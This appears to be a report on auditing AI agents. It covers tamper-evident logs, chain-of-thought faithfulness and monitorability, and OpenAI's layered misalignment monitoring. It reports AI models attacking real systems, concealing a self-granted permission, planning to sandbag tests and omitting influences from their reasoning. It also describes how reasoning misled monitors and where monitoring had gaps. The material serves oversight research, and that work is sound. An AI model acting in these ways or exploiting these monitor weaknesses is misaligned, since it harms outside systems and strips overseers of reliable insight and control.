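The facility requires prior approval for every query. To check compliance, the auditor needs to know whether and when someone approved each query. The log doesn't record this for any query, so the auditor can't determine from it whether the rule was followed. Adding entries for the two missing queries in the same format would raise coverage to 1.0, but the log would still lack the approval information.

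The log has no approval field, so it gives no evidence about whether the agent broke the rule. Someone may have approved all 20 queries by email. An approval field that read "none" for the 02:10 query would be evidence of a violation, assuming the field was reliable.

Now suppose the facility adds the field, and all 18 entries show approval before the query. The auditor still can't confirm that the agent followed the rule, because two queries have no entries. A single entry without prior approval, however, would have been enough to establish a violation. Proposition 1 describes one way a rule can be undecidable, so a log can avoid that problem and still be too incomplete to show compliance.

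The agent's log has 18 entries and no indication that two are missing, so the figure of 20 queries in the example must come from another source, most likely the database's own log. With that log added, the auditor has a record of all 20 queries and lacks only the approvals. If a ticketing system holds those, the auditor can add its records too, provided they identify the queries and the systems' clocks agree closely enough to show whether each approval came before its query.

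Redaction, like poor design, can leave a log without the fields needed to check whether a rule was followed. A full audit log may contain personal data and details of credentials, so a facility has good reasons to remove some fields. But if it removes the approver's name to protect staff privacy, it can no longer check that only permitted people approved queries. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and don't claim to have solved it.

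### Hash chains and signatures

A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect whether anyone changed an entry after the software wrote it. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access to the log can change it unnoticed. At level 1, the system prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

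A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text that produces the same string. Logging software uses it as follows:

1. It writes the first entry, e₁, and computes the hash h₁ = H(e₁).
2. It writes the second entry, e₂, and computes h₂ = H(e₂, h₁), so the second hash depends on both entries.
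3. It continues in the same way, with hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁) for each new entry.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

If someone later changes the time in entry 7 from 02:10 to 03:10, the recomputed hash h₇ no longer matches the stored one. Deleting entry 7 also breaks the chain, because h₈ depends on h₇. A chain protects less against someone who controls the entire log and can rebuild it, which is one reason to add signatures or keep copies of recent hashes on another system.

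To sign an entry digitally, the logging software uses a private key to compute a value from the entry or its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, but can't produce a valid one for a different entry. An outside auditor can therefore verify the log without trusting the computer that stores it. The auditor still has to trust whoever holds the private key, so a facility should keep the key where the agent's tools can't reach it.

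In the database example, the 18 entries could form an unbroken signed chain because the other two queries were never added to it. The chain shows that these 18 entries are the ones the software wrote, in this order. To find the missing two, an auditor would still need to compare the chain with the database's log.

A chain can't correct false entries either. If the software recorded the chemist's name because agent B used her credential, the chain will preserve that error. A signed log of the formal approvals in Toronto would likewise have preserved the outdated injection limit.

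Log entries also need protection from the moment the software writes them. If a facility keeps an ordinary log file through March and signs it on 1 April, the signature protects the file only from 1 April onwards and cannot rule out that someone changed it in March.

### Three experiments on auditability

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools that their group built. One is for inspecting agents before use, one for controlling them while they run, and one for reconstructing events afterwards.

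Agent Audit is a program for inspecting agents before use, which searches their code for known types of weakness without running it. It was tested on six well-known open-source projects, including the software-writing agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. Nearly two-thirds of the 617 concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

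These figures are indirect evidence about logs. A project can have a security flaw and still record its agents' actions well, although the paper reasonably argues that insecure tools make records harder to trust. The count may also include many false alarms. When the group scanned another agent, OpenClaw, a later version of the program produced 680 findings, and automated sorting classed 615 as probable false positives. For the six projects, the 134 findings in the highest confidence category are a safer basis for judgement than all 617.

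Aegis, a program tested on running agents, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes the call, its arguments, the output and the decision to a signed hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, because a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, checking all 465 tool calls in the main Toronto project room would have taken about four seconds.

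Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that its designers had selected, and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle attacks that the designers didn't think of. The timing result is more reliable, and it counters the objection that good logs would make agents too slow. Aegis doesn't record the full chain of delegation. It records the program that made the call and its session, so in the chemist's case it might identify agent B but not agent A or the chemist.

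The third experiment tested implicit execution tracing, a method for when logs are missing. It gives each agent's choice of words a faint statistical pattern tied to a secret key, so an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a finished text. In teams of four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages fairly well, with similarity scores of 0.912 to 0.949.

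In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution to individual agents fell sharply, to between 21.51% and 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the alternatives. An auditor could not responsibly blame one agent on such evidence. The method also needs the patterns to be in place before the agents write anything, and it can only identify which agent wrote a text. If agent B had deleted a record at 02:10 without writing about it, the method could not attribute the deletion.

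Nian and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three experiments followed one real system from a rule violation to a supported verdict, and that they studied no commercial systems. Their results are good evidence that protected logging is practical, but weaker evidence of how auditable today's agents are.

### What agent logs usually record

A broader survey by Wang and colleagues reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares where logging systems observe an agent, what they record and how they capture it. The survey excludes industrial documentation and papers that only introduce tools, so it is a better guide to what researchers have designed than to what secured facilities have installed.

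Agent logs commonly include inputs, results, times, costs and the context of the run, which are the easiest things to capture because they already pass through the agent's software. Fewer systems record the permissions that governed an action. Many log individual calls to models and tools in detail but record interactions between agents less consistently. For the 02:10 query, a typical log might therefore contain the query, the answer and the time, but not the handoff from A to B or what B had permission to do.

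Most of the systems log from inside the agent's own software. Only a few also observe the agent from outside that software, and an auditor needs both to compare the software's logs with other systems' records.

Converting logs to a common format makes them easier to search, but Wang and colleagues warn that a uniform structure doesn't guarantee equivalent meaning. One system may record "completed" when a tool returns any answer, and another only when the task has succeeded. If both entries are in the same column, a reader may take them to mean the same thing.

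Logs record an agent's reasoning less consistently than its inputs and results. Reasoning is logged only if the model writes it out and the software saves it. Otherwise, an analyst can only infer it later from the agent's actions.

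## What is missing when a log holds outputs but not reasoning?

Suppose the laboratory repairs its logs. The entry for the 02:10 query now shows the approval, the permissions in force and the chain of delegation from the chemist through agent A to agent B, and the database's log matches it. An auditor can establish what agent B did and on whose authority, but she may still not know why it queried those records.

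### From an action to a reason

Suppose the query also returned records from another group's project. Agent B had permission to read them, so no check failed, but the chemist's request didn't mention that project. At least four explanations would fit these facts.

| Explanation | What the agent might have written beforehand | What the facility would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reading of the task | The two groups ran these reactions jointly, so the summary needs both sets | Nothing |
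| Misunderstanding | "All records" means the records of every project | The wording of the instructions |
| Excess zeal | The request covers one project, but more data would make a better summary | The agent's permissions |
| Unauthorised aim | The records would be useful for something nobody asked for | Possibly whether to use the model at all |

All four explanations can produce the same query, at the same time and with the same result. If they do, a log that holds only the query, the time and the result is equally likely under each explanation, so it gives the auditor no reason to prefer one. After reading it, she should have the same opinion of the agent's reasons as she had before.

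The second premise is the weakest, because it is strictly true only for short records. Over a long run, an agent that misunderstood its task might correct itself after an error message, and an agent with its own aim would eventually have to do something with the data. Thirty hours of actions therefore usually contain some evidence about the agent's reasons, while a single permitted query contains hardly any.

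A real example comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. An observer who saw only the network traffic would have seen three models attacking real targets. Their recorded reasoning differed a good deal:

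- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of the fictional target.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't, and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

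The researchers then reran the models from partway through the transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions about scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but they look like a poor remedy for Mythos 5.

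Finding this out takes much longer than listing the actions. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared 11 weeks later. It identifies such actions in nine of 43 runs and investigates what they reveal about the model.

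### How much a record should change the auditor's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let A be the hypothesis that the agent had an unauthorised aim, and R the record. Then

odds of A after reading R = odds of A before × P(R | A) / P(R | not A)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often such a record would appear if the agent had an unauthorised aim with how often it would appear otherwise.

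Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of queries like this one come from an unauthorised aim. A low starting figure seems right. Diario TI (2026), a technology news site, reports that Google DeepMind had a prototype monitor review about a million tasks by coding agents, and that the company classified most of the flagged events as misunderstandings or excess zeal. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

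With the action log alone, the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 99, and the probability stays at 1%.

Now suppose the auditor also has the agent's chain of thought, and it contains a remark that the records would be useful for something outside the task. Say such a remark turns up in 50% of runs with an unauthorised aim and 10% of runs without one. (A model may make it idly, or mean a later step of the same job.) The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, the odds become 5 to 99, and the probability is

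5 / (5 + 99) ≈ 4.8%

The agent is still about 20 times as likely to be innocent as not, so the remark doesn't prove an unauthorised aim. It is much more useful for deciding which transcripts to read. Among 10,000 such queries, 100 would come from an unauthorised aim, and the remark would appear in 50 of those and in 990 of the other 9,900. A reviewer who read all 1,040 transcripts with the remark would find half of the bad cases. If she read 1,040 transcripts picked at random, she would find about ten.

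If the remark is absent from the reasoning, that should reassure her only a little. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.9, which lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.56%. Raising it from 1% to 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. Multiplying the ratios for several suspicious remarks in one transcript would overstate the evidence, because a model that misread its task in its first paragraph will probably repeat the misreading in the next ten.

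All of this depends on the ratio of 5, which is invented. If agents with an unauthorised aim made the remark as often as other agents, the ratio would be 1, and the reasoning would be as uninformative as the action log.

### Is it enough to judge the actions?

One can object that overseers don't need the agent's reasoning, because harm comes from what an agent does. If it deletes a database, the data is lost regardless of what the model wrote beforehand, and blocking the deletion protects the database whether the agent is confused or malicious. Overseers don't have to determine what the model intended, which may not even be a well-defined question.

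The objection is right wherever someone can write down in advance which actions are unacceptable. The Toronto laboratory's cap on injections works the same way whether the agent exceeds it by mistake or on purpose. Anthropic's tests of its current safeguards against the three break-ins it had studied in depth also support the objection. The cyberattack filters it ships with a released model would have blocked all three, and the filters that block dangerous actions by coding agents would have blocked two.

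The objection is weaker for actions that are acceptable for one reason and not for another. An agent that does AI research may drop 40 data points from an experiment because the sensor failed, or because the result looks better without them. The logged edit is the same in either case. A reviewer could rerun the analysis and judge the result on its merits, but that means repeating part of the agent's work, and nobody can do it for every edit.

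Past actions are also a poor guide to future ones. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, in reply to people who say it doesn't matter how an agent succeeds. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considers it, but a facility would want to know which of the two it was about to connect to its instruments. Kirgis and colleagues cite o3, an older OpenAI model, which wrote that it should answer some physics questions wrongly because performing too well would bring a penalty.

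A facility can rely mostly on judging agents' actions if their permissions are narrow and their actions are reversible. That isn't enough when agents have broad permissions for open-ended research, because most of the questionable things they might do are allowed.

### What recorded reasoning adds

Kirgis and colleagues tried log analysis on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow a policy document. The usual score estimates the share of tasks an agent would complete correctly in all five of five attempts. The researchers had results from 13 models.

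The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every model failed and tasks that the more capable models failed more often, which is a sign that the task is broken. They then gave two language models the full prompt, the agent's log, its submission and the official answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the submission deserved to pass. Finally, they checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine conflicted with the policy document, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

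Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the models had averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the low scores on that half of the test mostly reflected errors in the tasks. Logs also showed differences between models that the scores did not. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score, but on 13 tasks in which the customer pushed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and break the policy.

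This is a strong case for keeping complete logs, but it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, because a reader can often tell from the conversation and tool calls alone that an official answer contradicts the policy. To measure the reasoning's contribution, someone has to compare monitors that read it with monitors that don't, or test what a monitor can work out from the reasoning alone.

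Guan and colleagues designed tests of the latter kind, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) later used on 12 models. A monitor reads a model's chain of thought and some context, but not its final answer, and has to predict something about the model's behaviour. There are three types of test:

- In an intervention test, the researchers run the same questions with and without some outside influence, such as a hint. They measure how the influence changes the model's behaviour, and the monitor judges whether it shows in the reasoning.
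- In a process test, the monitor looks for steps that the model needed in order to solve the task.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts a feature of the final response.

One of the scores is the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) and specificity (the share of harmless cases that it does not flag). A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and 20% of harmless ones scores √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, so it scores √(1 × 0) = 0.

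Direct comparisons have produced conflicting results. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes tests, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which monitors that read the reasoning found problems they missed when they saw only the actions. The same article reports a British test with the opposite result.

### Do models write down what influenced them?

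A chain of thought is evidence of an agent's reasons only to the extent that it reflects what produced the action. Researchers call this faithfulness.

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They slipped hints about the answer into exam questions, picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Exame's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up a justification for the wrong answer and left out the hint.

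For an auditor, 25% would mean that the decisive influence was missing from three transcripts in four, though that may overstate the problem. In July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava argued that a hint can shape the written steps without the model ever naming it. They found that more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures, at least for some models. Their criticism is fair, but it gives limited reassurance to someone reading a log, who needs to see the influence and can't run several faithfulness measures on every query.

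Both models in the 2025 experiment are now old, and the newer evidence mostly concerns a different influence, the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI studied how often six of its models wrote down this suspicion. Exame reports that, depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent. A facility that tunes a monitor on staged exercises may therefore be using reasoning that differs from what its agents write during ordinary work.

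Models can also suspect they are being tested without writing it down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the result. The judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This count includes cases in which the model said so openly, so it doesn't measure how often the model hid its awareness. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An auditor who knew only that a test had influenced the agent wouldn't know the size or direction of the effect either.

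Occasionally a written reason looks false rather than incomplete. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gave itself a permission it shouldn't have had, removed the traces and described this as tidying up. Its internal activity suggested concealment. Anthropic called such cases extremely rare. Few facilities could check a written reason this way, because they would need access to the model's internal activity.

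### Can models control what they write?

Incomplete reasoning would still be useful if its gaps were accidental. It would be a more serious problem if a model could choose what to leave out, but the evidence on this was encouraging in early 2026.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes more than 14,000 tasks that researchers at OpenAI and three universities built to test how well models follow instructions about their reasoning. A typical task asks a genetics question and tells the model not to use the word "chromosome" while it reasons. Among more than 13 models, success ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models scored below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters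 long. Another OpenAI model used a forbidden word, wrote that it had slipped up, and then used the word four more times.

OpenAI took the low scores as a good sign for monitoring, but its assessment had changed by the autumn. Diario TI reports that, according to the company, models such as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, have gained control over what their reasoning reveals. Diario TI gives no number for Astra, so it is unclear how far its score is from 0.3%. Even so, a facility that chose its monitoring based on the March results may now be running a model to which they don't apply.

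Control is only a rough guide to how well monitoring works. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that, across its 12 models, the relationship between the two depended on the kind of control requested and the monitoring test used. This makes sense, since avoiding the word "chromosome" is a different skill from hiding a plan. Someone who wants to know whether a monitor can catch a certain behaviour has to test for that behaviour.

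A simpler check is whether the text is usable at all. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate reasoning on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. (Coverage here doesn't mean the share of an agent's activity that a log records.) The frontier models they tested did well on both. A facility could run this check regularly to notice if a new version of a model began to write in fragments. However, the check measures how a model writes by default, and Emmons and colleagues say it can't replace tests against deliberately evasive models.

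Models' reasoning may not stay legible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called legible reasoning a fragile opportunity and listed ways to lose it. Training pressure on the text might make it less legible, or information about the monitoring might change how a model behaves. Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in numbers instead of words, which would leave an auditor very little to read even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

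### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

According to Diario TI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that a monitor reviewing one incident involving Mythos 5 flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. This result challenges the assumption that a monitor should see as much as possible.

Diario TI infers from the figures that reasoning which justifies an action can mislead the monitor. Anthropic reached the same conclusion when it ran new monitors of its own on the reasoning from its past incidents. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's text led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody.

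The British test that Exame reports is similar. AISI used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. With only the record of actions, the monitor missed 19% of the transcripts that contained a violation. With the full chain of thought added, it missed 51%. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of transcripts or explain the decline. The 32-point gap would be convincing over several hundred transcripts but much less so over twenty. AISI also warns that models from one family may share blind spots, so a monitor from another company might have done better.

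An ideal Bayesian reader does no worse on average with more evidence, because she can ignore it. A monitor that does worse with the reasoning than without it is giving the text too much weight. It treats "this is only a simulation" as a fact about the environment, when the text shows only what the model wrote about the environment. Anthropic's investigators made much the same mistake at first. In July 2026 they said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

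METR's figures support only narrow conclusions because they come from one incident, in which the model wrote at length that nothing was real. They also measure how many actions were flagged, not how accurate the monitor was. Many steps in a break-in, such as listing the files in a folder, are harmless in themselves, so a perfect monitor might flag well under 100% of them. The 50% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same monitor flags actions in ordinary sessions. If it flagged half of those too, it would be no better than chance at telling the two apart.

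A monitor that flagged only 1% of actions may still have caught the incident. In a run of 1,000 actions, that would be ten flags, and a person who read one of them promptly might have stopped the run. But in a facility that produces thousands of flags a day, all ten could just as easily have gone unread.

The figures probably come from METR's October review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, though Diario TI doesn't say which METR document it used. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but METR says there were no redactions and that it changed none of its conclusions.

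These results don't justify discarding the reasoning. A facility could run two monitors, one that reads only the actions and one that reads everything, and have reviewers examine the cases where they disagree. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors would have disagreed sharply, and reviewers could have traced the disagreement to the passages where the model argued that its actions were harmless. The extra monitor costs money and produces more false alarms, so this makes the most sense for agents that can do serious damage.

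### When the supplier keeps the reasoning

So far the auditor has had the agent's full reasoning to read, but often she won't have it. When a laboratory rents a commercial model over the internet, the supplier often returns only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model, or no reasoning at all. Suppliers have a commercial reason to withhold the full text, since a competitor could use it to train its own model.

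A summary of an agent's reasoning is a second model's account of what the first one wrote, and the auditor can't compare it with the original. A good summariser keeps the main argument and drops asides, so it would probably drop a remark about using the records for something else.

Suppose the earlier figures still apply, but the summariser keeps the remark only one time in five, whether or not the agent had an unauthorised aim. If the remark appears in a summary, it is as strong evidence as before, and the probability of an unauthorised aim still rises from 1% to 4.8%. But the remark now appears in only 10% of the runs with an unauthorised aim, down from 50%. If it doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.98, and the probability falls only from 1% to 0.92%. A summary without the remark is therefore almost no evidence that the agent's aims were authorised. The full text without the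 remark was also fairly weak evidence, since it lowered the probability only to 0.56%.

If the log holds no reasoning, the facility can judge only the agent's actions. It could ask the agent to state a reason before each tool call and log that reason. This takes little effort and will catch many honest misunderstandings, because an agent that has misread its instructions will usually reveal the mistake in its stated reason without noticing. But a stated reason is part of the model's output. The models that could rarely follow instructions about their reasoning did so about half the time in their final answers, so a model can shape a reason written for the log more easily than its working text. The facility should label the reason as the agent's statement and store it separately from any recorded chain of thought, or an auditor may mistake one for the other.

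Buyers with more influence than a laboratory also face limits on how they can use a model's reasoning. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning of OpenAI models only with other OpenAI models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also prevented AISI from using a monitor from a different company, the most obvious remedy for shared blind spots.

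A log without reasoning would also make a serious incident harder to investigate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks that to find an agent's "motives", investigators need to trace how its reasoning developed over the incident, run the model again and analyse its training data. Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 from the middle of a transcript because it owned the model and had kept the text. A customer with only an action log and summaries can't do this alone, and the supplier may have retired that version of the model by the time anyone asks.

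A facility can deal with some of this before it signs a contract. It can ask whether the supplier stores the full reasoning and for how long, who may read it after an incident, and whether that version of the model will remain available for reruns. It can also run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep all of the reasoning, although it may have to accept a less capable model.

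## How do AI developers monitor agents in their own research systems?

A company that runs its own models can keep the full chain of thought instead of relying on a supplier's summaries, measure the model's internal activity as it works, and compare both with its own network logs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that does all of this. Misalignment here means conduct that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving a user or acting without authorisation.

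An agent's activity passes through up to four layers of software before the system alerts a person. The early layers use little computing power and handle a lot of traffic, while the later ones examine fewer cases more closely. The figures for coverage and alert times are OpenAI's own, as reported in Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) and a news report by the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit.

### Activation probes

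A language model processes text in many successive stages. At each stage, a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, represents the text so far. Similar situations tend to produce similar patterns in these numbers, and a small program called an activation probe can learn to recognise some of these patterns.

In the simplest version, researchers build one as follows:

1. They collect sessions and label them, for example 1 if the agent deceived its user and 0 if it didn't.
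2. They run the model on these sessions and save the activations a = (a₁, …, a_d) from one stage.
3. They fit a weight for each activation, and a constant b, so that the score p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)) comes out close to 1 for the deceptive sessions and close to 0 for the others. Here w·a means each activation times its weight, added up.
4. While the model works, the probe computes p and flags the activity if p is at least some threshold t.

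If w·a + b = −1, for instance, the score is about 0.27. A probe with a threshold of 0.1 would flag that activity, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would not. Setting the threshold involves the same tradeoff as with a fingerprint lock, but mistakes have different consequences. A false alarm from a probe only leads to a closer check by more software, so OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.

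Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Monitoring a language model with a second one about as capable can double the running cost, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest of recent research. A probe adds almost nothing because it uses activations the model computes anyway. The digest also describes work in which combining probes with a larger classifier reduced both cost and errors. That work concerned users who try to misuse a model, so it's only indirect evidence about agents that misbehave on their own.

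A probe learns from examples, and OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect kinds of misalignment that are unfamiliar to them. It therefore also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag to the next layer. If the probes flagged 2% of sessions (an invented figure), the next layer would receive

2% + 5% × 98% = 6.9%

of all sessions, or about one in 14.

A session that the probes miss has a one in 20 chance of being randomly sampled for further review, so the sample will probably miss a single incident. It is much more likely to reveal a problem that the probes miss repeatedly. If they miss the same problem in n sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those sessions is 1 − 0.95^n, which reaches 95% at n = 59. OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate how many problems the probes miss overall. Three problems in the sample would suggest about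 60 in all the unflagged traffic, although this counts only problems that the next layer detects.

Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of the coding agent Codex both skip the probes. In frontier reinforcement learning, OpenAI's most capable models attempt tasks and the training software adjusts them according to a score, called the reward. NDTV Profit gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason for skipping them, which probably means that they would flag too much of this work to be a useful filter. All of this work goes directly to the next layer, so the 5% sample does not apply to it.

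### A second model reads the session

The next layer is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

The reviewer gets the same context that the agent had when it acted, which it needs because many actions are acceptable only in context. An agent that deletes a folder of results may be destroying evidence, or its user may have asked for the deletion 20 messages earlier. But the reviewer also lacks any information that the agent lacked. If the session doesn't show whether a server belongs to a test or to a real company, the reviewer can't tell either, and it may follow the agent's reasoning to the wrong answer, as Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5.

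For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, the review takes place at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). OpenAI is moving towards reviewing this work at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an action can go unreviewed.

### Investigators and telemetry

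If the reviewer flags something, an investigating AI agent takes over the case. It can look up what an evaluation was for, read the monitored agent's history across all its context windows, and put the events in order. It can also examine the evidence by writing code and running it in an isolated environment.

OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may require someone to intervene, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or entering a system without authorisation. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even when nothing is in immediate danger. An agent that made up a missing measurement would probably be a case for alignment researchers and would not need an urgent response.

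For sensitive workloads, OpenAI runs a further automated investigation that compares the transcript with outside evidence, including network logs, system telemetry and information from earlier incidents. It applies this to internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. The comparison can correct a reviewer that relied on the agent's text. If an agent wrote that its environment was simulated, but the network log records a connection to an outside company at that minute, the log is much better evidence of where the traffic went.

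The security investigator then uses the combined evidence to decide whether to alert a person. On workloads without the telemetry comparison, it can alert someone directly. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases, because a pattern that looks minor in one session may be important if it appears in 50.

### Who gets an alert, and when

OpenAI reviews some types of agent work more thoroughly than others, and how quickly a person hears about a problem also depends on the type of work. In the table, paging means sending an alert that calls a responder to the case immediately.

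| Type of work | Where the review starts | Comparison with telemetry | When an alert can page someone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Model-based reviewer | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal Codex use | Model-based reviewer | Yes | Paging is off |
| Evaluations | Activation probes | Yes | Working hours |
| Other monitored internal work | Activation probes | If the workload is sensitive | Working hours |

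OpenAI says that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools. It says it also monitors all internal Codex traffic and "most" workloads of models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model. The amount of activity reviewed doesn't establish how much misconduct the system recognises, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates.

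Where paging is on, top-priority security alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. The responders review the evidence, examine the affected systems and try to contain the problem, while some critical alerts pause the work automatically. In September, the monitors flagged a breach of isolation during a training run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If reviews happened every 30 minutes and alerts took another 15, a responder would normally hear about a recognised problem within about 45 minutes. However, alert times give no information about the problems that the monitors miss, and neither does OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, which is the company's own reconstruction.

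OpenAI doesn't page people around the clock for everything because of false alarms. With 100,000 sessions a day and one false alarm in every 10,000, responders would get ten false pages a day, and people woken by false alarms every night soon respond more slowly. But agents also run outside office hours. A 40-hour working week covers about 24% of the hours in a week, so if incidents occurred evenly over time, roughly three in four would happen when alerts from most of OpenAI's monitored work couldn't page anyone.

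Internal Codex use gets the most thorough review, but its alerts are the slowest to reach a person. A model reviews all of the traffic, which should give investigators a good account of an incident afterwards, but an urgent alert has to wait until somebody looks. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would be a substantial improvement at night, because work would no longer continue until someone saw the alert. Some harmless jobs would stop too, and someone would have to restart them in the morning.

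### What changed during 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described a simpler system for its internal coding agents. One of its most capable models at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. The company said this covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. It had found agents that were too ready to work around restrictions to finish a task, but no evidence of scheming or sabotage.

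The 99.9% figure was a share of coding traffic only, and OpenAI's agents also did other work. The attack on Hugging Face in July began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running. A company could therefore have reported almost complete coverage in March without monitoring the agents that caused its worst incident of the summer. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, tested the monitoring in use until 21 July and found that some of the traffic it should have covered had not been reviewed. OpenAI reports that it has fixed most of the weaknesses they identified.

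By October, the monitoring covered training and evaluations as well as internal use, and it had gained the probes, the separate investigators and the comparison with telemetry. It isn't clear that human review of coding agents became any faster, because sending a case to a reviewer within 30 minutes, as OpenAI described in March, isn't directly comparable to the paging described in the later account.

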